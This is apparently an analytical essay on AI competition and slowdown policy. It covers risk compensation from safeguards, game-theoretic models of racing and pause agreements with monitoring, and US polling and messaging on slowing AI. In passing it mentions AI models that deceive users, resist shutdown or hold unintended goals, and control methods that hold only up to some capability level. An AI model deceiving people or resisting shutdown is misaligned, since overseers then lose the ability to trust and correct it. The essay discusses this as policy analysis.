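Suppose g is 0.5 and a new safeguard cuts the hazard from 0.15 to 0.06. If the companies were already racing, the safeguard lowers the chance of a disaster within ten years from 78% to 45%. But if they were pacing, the chance rises from zero to 45%, because pacing can't last at the lower hazard.

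Economists call this risk compensation. People who feel safer take more risks, as some drivers may do when they wear seat belts. Usually this cancels only part of the benefit, but competition can make it cancel more. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the research group Modeling Cooperation, describes how this can happen. If a breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance and everyone adopts it, companies can build more powerful and riskier systems to beat their rivals, until AI is as dangerous as it was before.

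According to Modeling Cooperation, companies that care little about safety may already be building the most powerful systems they can. A safety improvement then reduces the danger, because these companies can't respond by building something more powerful. Careful companies have more room to take extra risk, so small improvements may achieve little and only very large ones are sure to help. In the model, a safety improvement can even raise the total risk, but the group thinks this is very unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

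*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found a similar effect in races between states. When states are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can encourage states to use them, which reduces or reverses the benefit.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 fits part of this pattern, because better safeguards allowed the release as well as making it safer. This doesn't show the net effect was bad.

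More computing power can also have mixed effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their compute between performance and safety. In this model, cheaper compute increases the danger if more powerful systems are much harder to make safe.

For example, suppose four times as much compute doubles what a company achieves in both safety and performance research, but doubling performance makes a given level of safety 2.8 times as hard to reach. If the company quadruples its compute for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2/2.8, or about 0.71. Odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1, which raises the chance of disaster from 10% to about 14%. To keep the chance at 10%, the company would have to increase the share of compute it uses for safety.

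Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidizing a careful company can backfire. A large enough subsidy puts the company far enough ahead to concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy to a company only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes everyone less safe, because it can intensify the race. This is a problem for people who want to help the most responsible developer get ahead, unless they can give it a very large advantage.

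These models don't show how strong risk compensation is in real AI companies. They give safety researchers a reason to ask what a company will do with their results, but not a reason to stop the research.

### Why safety research needs the power to stop

Much safety research detects problems in AI models without fixing them. Researchers test whether a model can help make weapons, whether it deceives its users and whether it has picked up goals its developers didn't intend. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that such research is worth much less if nobody can stop or delay a dangerous model.

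The model builds on Carlsmith's picture of a developer that is safe only while its capabilities stay within the range it can handle. Testing shows when the developer is about to leave that range, but the developer stays inside it only by holding back. Methods for controlling models that may be misaligned have a similar limit. Most researchers accept that these methods work only up to some level of capability, so somebody has to keep the models below that level.

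If tests catch 80% of dangerous models and the company holds back half of those it catches, it stops 40% of the dangerous models. Improving the tests so that they catch 90% raises this to 45%. If the company keeps the old tests but holds back three quarters of the dangerous models it catches, it stops 60%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race leaves less time for research at each stage. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Competition also pulls people and AI systems into capabilities work.

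The argument is strongest for tests of models that a company is about to train, use or release. It is weaker for research that directly fixes a problem, such as a method that makes a model more honest, because a racing company might adopt the method if doing so took little time or money. A test that a model fails can still reduce the danger when the company ignores the result, but only if it leads someone else, such as a government or the public, to act.

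### The case for racing

Supporters of racing answer that the power to stop is of little use to a country whose rival won't stop. AGI could speed up science, industry and weapons development so much that the first country to control it could dominate the others. If an authoritarian government got there first, it might spread repression and make its rule permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that hoping for an international safety treaty "seems fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this passage and disputes the conclusion.

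American politicians make similar arguments. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The article also quotes Chinese experts who think Americans on both sides of the debate want to hold China back, which suggests there is little trust between the two countries.

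Racing may also help safety. Alignment researchers benefit from more capable models, so a country that falls behind in capabilities may also fall behind in alignment. And a country needs a lead if it wants to slow down near the end of the race.

Suppose a careful country estimates a 30% risk of catastrophe if it builds AGI first and a 50% risk if its less careful rival does. If the rival will race regardless, stopping raises the risk by 20 percentage points and gives the rival control if humanity survives. Suppose instead that stopping might persuade the rival to stop too, which would cut the risk to 10%. Stopping then lowers the risk only if the chance of persuading the rival is above 50%.

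The dispute is therefore largely about how the rival would respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

They argue that the shared dangers lower the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1. This makes an agreement more valuable, but a country facing a racing rival still gets more from racing than from stopping. They are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race.

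They also doubt that winning would bring lasting control. The winner might need a very large lead, and rivals could reduce that lead by stealing models or attacking data centres. AGI would create dangers that technical alignment doesn't solve, including a war to stop the leader and misuse of AGI by whoever controls it.

The United States may be able to slow down without losing its lead. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which becomes more valuable as AI takes over more research. Parrack also considers how this advantage could fail, for instance if China pooled its compute or export controls broke down.

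In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a racing follower to the single-company model and finds some support for both sides. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe, using the same illustrative dangers as before.

| Policy | If the danger ends when one country finishes | If it continues until both finish |
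|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader follows a monthly risk cap | 97% | 99% |
| Leader may use only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

In this model, two of the AI Futures Project's options, the risk cap and the older-models rule, make the world less safe. They slow the leader late in development, which gives the follower time to reach equally dangerous capabilities with less safety knowledge. An early pause does much better, but only if the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other country's AI.

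### How long can an agreed pause last?

If both countries pause, neither loses its place. But in Gan's model their compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later has more chips for secret research and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 if it cheated after one year and 5.7 after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

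Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without being answered gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only 1. With a chance p of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 32%. As the time available to respond shrinks, reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, since that is all it gains from the agreement. At the cost Gan assumes, this buys enough monitoring only while the countries have at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and the agreement can no longer support itself.

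| Change from the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a cheat needs a 12-month lead to win | 12.4 |
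| The countries are equal, and a cheat needs a 6-month lead to win | Never holds |

In this case, faster shared safety research extends the pause because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring.

None of these pauses lasts as long as the five-year pause (2035 to 2040) in the AI Futures Project's international plan. But the model's dates depend on invented payoffs and monitoring costs, so they aren't forecasts. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would usually succeed. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

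The threat to restart must also be credible. In Gan's main example, the governments think a race is much less dangerous than the model's simulations suggest. If they accepted those simulations, the leader would at first rather let its rival cheat than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race less deadly, and the agreement would then hold only until month 10.4. So greater danger doesn't always make restraint easier to sustain, although it does in Fudenberg and Koh's game.

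Negotiators could try to keep the follower's research capacity from growing during the pause by limiting chips as well as research. If that worked, the follower in Gan's model would need as long to catch up in the third year as in the first. Inspectors would then have to look for hidden chip factories and data centres as well as forbidden training runs.

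## How the public responds to calls to slow down AI

Elected governments are more likely to slow AI if voters want them to. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and most support nearly every limit pollsters describe. But nobody seems to have tested whether Americans respond better to a call to slow AI down or to a call to make it safe.

### Polls on the speed of AI

In late September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Another 27% thought it was about right, according to the news report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% said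 "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

Other polls from 2026 had similar results. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

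The figure was only 49% in a 2023 survey reported in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Different pollsters ran these surveys, so differences in their methods may explain some of the increase. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI stayed at 50–52% from 2023 to June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). AI development has sped up since 2023, so more people may object to its speed without being more worried about AI in general.

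Some pollsters have asked people to weigh speed against safety. About 80% of adults told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slows AI development, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a similar preference among 1,741 registered voters. But these questions present slower progress as a drawback of safety rules, so the answers don't show how many people want a slowdown in its own right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a September poll, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

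Few voters treat AI as an urgent issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted around early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. Even among those who expected extinction, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two. A politician who ignores these voters' views on AI may therefore lose few votes.

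### Support for a pause, a ban or safety tests

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, released a poll with its October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company it hired surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must have supported both, although the two can't happen at the same time.

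On a separate question about how superhuman AI should be developed, 30% said never, and 34% said only once people have confirmed that they can control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in a statement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). That 95% is everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible", including people who were undecided and the about 11% of respondents who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

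Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description of superhuman AI that respondents read before answering the poll. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said that many researchers think AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks. Most people probably hadn't thought about this before, so the poll measures their reaction to a short briefing more than their existing beliefs.

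Respondents who knew more about AI's current abilities were more cautious. Among those who scored high on a quiz about these abilities, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, which is itself a reason to be cautious. By contrast, 52% of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development.

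In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents had to choose between policies, and the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of the questions. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research proved such systems safe. The guardrails option would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks.

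| Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation? | Guardrails 78% | No regulation 8% |
| A ban or no regulation? | Ban 63% | No regulation 17% |
| A ban or guardrails? | Ban 21% | Guardrails 66% |
| Should companies have to show they can control AI smarter than humans before building it? | Agree 82% | Disagree 8% |
| Should companies have to run safety tests before releasing the most powerful systems? | Support 71% | Oppose 13% |
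| Should government experts test models for national security risks? | Support 59% | Oppose 23% |

Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that the 63% were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry. This seems right, but the question may have made guardrails sound better than they are. They would include "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for much more capable models. Voters might choose differently if they were told this.

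Question wording can matter just as much in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI says in its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) that 73% of Britons favour "halting the quick development of superintelligence". Both people who want superintelligence developed slowly and people who never want it developed could agree with that.

There seems to be much less polling on public money for safety research. When the AI Policy Institute asked about authorising a federal office to test AI, about two thirds of Democrats and of Republicans supported it. But people can support such an office in a poll without giving up anything else the money could buy.

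### Does the message make a difference?

A poll can't show how a campaign's choice of message affects opinion, because people who hear different messages may already differ in other ways. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning messages at random. Existing experiments mostly vary which danger people hear about and leave out proposals for addressing it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of messages. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall.

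These scores are relative, so they don't show how many people any message would persuade. Even the lowest-scoring message could work better than no message. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician. Most of them work for groups that want to mobilise the public, and they were looking for the best way to do it.

The message-testing firm Engagious (2026) found in an earlier round of research that people supported six AI policies, including safety tests, a "kill switch" and a stronger public say over data centres, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for such rules may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone, though a campaign for a worldwide halt probably does, since it asks people to give up much more.

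People can also change their minds about the danger quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about existential risk. Their median estimate of the risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and those who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. But there was no comparison group, and people who go to such a talk aren't typical. The result also doesn't show whether they became more willing to act.

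A message that does well in polls may still do little to get people to sign a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which chatbots tried to change people's attitudes or get them to do things such as sign real petitions and donate to charity. The chatbots had sizeable effects on behaviour, but the researchers found no sign that these were correlated with the effects on attitudes.

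A direct test of the two framings would need at least four groups. One would read a call to slow AI down, another a call to make it safe, a third a call to prohibit superintelligence, and the fourth something unrelated. The first three texts should have the same author, length and description of the danger, and differ only in the remedy. A useful starting point would be the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which participants answered questions before and after reading a packet of articles.

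Researchers should measure support for each policy separately, because a message could raise support for one and lower it for another. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) already has separate scales for slowing AI and for banning its most advanced forms. Researchers should also offer every participant two real petitions to sign, one for a slowdown and one for safety funding. Campaigners for the two causes would be helping each other if the call to slow down increased signatures for safety funding, and competing if it reduced them.

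The experiment would have to be large. If 10% of people sign after one message and 12% after another, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, or about 15,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Hackenburg and colleagues' two experiments combined had roughly that total.

### Why people said "pacing" instead of "pause"

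In 2023, campaigners asked for a pause. By 2026, many people inside the AI companies were talking about "pacing" or a "speed limit". In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the rocket off.

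Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who signed the July statement on pacing, said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". He meant slower than the speed he expects once AI automates its own development.

Suppose capabilities advance by 1 unit a month today, as in the earlier toy example, and automated research would raise this to 10. Holding the rate at 3 would cut the expected speed by 70%, but capabilities would still advance three times as fast as now. If safety continued to advance by 0.6 units a month, the gap would grow by 2.4 units a month instead of today's 0.4. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so their survey answers can't count as support for this kind of pacing.

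The word "pacing" has practical advantages. People who want better medicines and chatbots can support pacing without giving them up, and a company can agree to it without stopping work. "Speed limit" has the same appeal and also suggests a rule that applies to everyone. But a speed limit needs a number, and one commenter who liked the phrase because it avoided some of the problems with "pause" admitted having no idea how to measure the speed.

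The softer word can also hide disagreement. Ball and Drake Thomas of Anthropic both signed the statement, but Ball thinks AI will probably go extremely well if people are moderately careful, while Thomas sees a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. Thomas called the statement's description of what to do with the extra time "a little vague", and listed more specific uses, such as much better interpretability and a strong system of outside auditors. The two would probably disagree about a law that set an actual speed.

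People who call for slowing AI can't control how others interpret their words. Employees at leading AI companies asked for "the option to buy time", but CBS News reported their request under the headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders described it as a "pause button" when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, demanding that they pause AI development immediately.

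Something similar happened with the 2025 superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute presented it as a call for controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development", while Fortune called it a moratorium. The institute's wording separates the AI that people want from the AI they fear, which might appeal to more voters. But to enforce a ban on superintelligence, governments would probably have to limit how far the most capable general models could advance, which is a form of capability restraint. No experiment seems to have shown which wording the public prefers.

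### The votes against data centres

In November 2026, American voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that AI runs in, and mostly sided against them. Opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Most of these voters may not have been trying to prevent a catastrophe, but some people who are trying to prevent one see them as useful allies. Blocking data centres could slow capabilities whatever the motive, and could reduce the overhang after a pause. These voters have also acted on their concerns, rather than only telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

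The argument against relying on such allies predates the votes. In the discussion of Grace's essay, one reader suggested working with movements that already opposed AI companies over issues such as privacy. Another replied that these movements would seek remedies for their own complaints, and a privacy complaint doesn't naturally lead to a limit on the size of AI models. Opponents of data centres are a better fit, because they want to stop the hardware itself. But many of them may drop their objections if a company pays for its own power plant and uses less water, even though the AI inside will be just as capable.

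A local vote is also a crude way to slow AI. A company can build in another town or another country, and if it builds less in the United States, the American lead in compute over China could shrink. Suppose the votes leave a company with 10% less compute than it expected. If its compute doubles every six months, this delays it by only about four weeks. The company also decides what to cut. If it has 90 units of compute instead of 100, it can keep all 50 units it planned for capabilities research and take the whole loss from customers and safety research.

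Some of the opposition to data centres seems to be about AI itself. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether to allow or ban a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. That fell to 38% when the data centre came with AI guardrails, which covered safety, security and retraining for workers but did not mention bills or water. Campaigners for safety rules could try to win over the voters who switched, but campaigners who want fewer data centres would lose them once companies accepted the rules.
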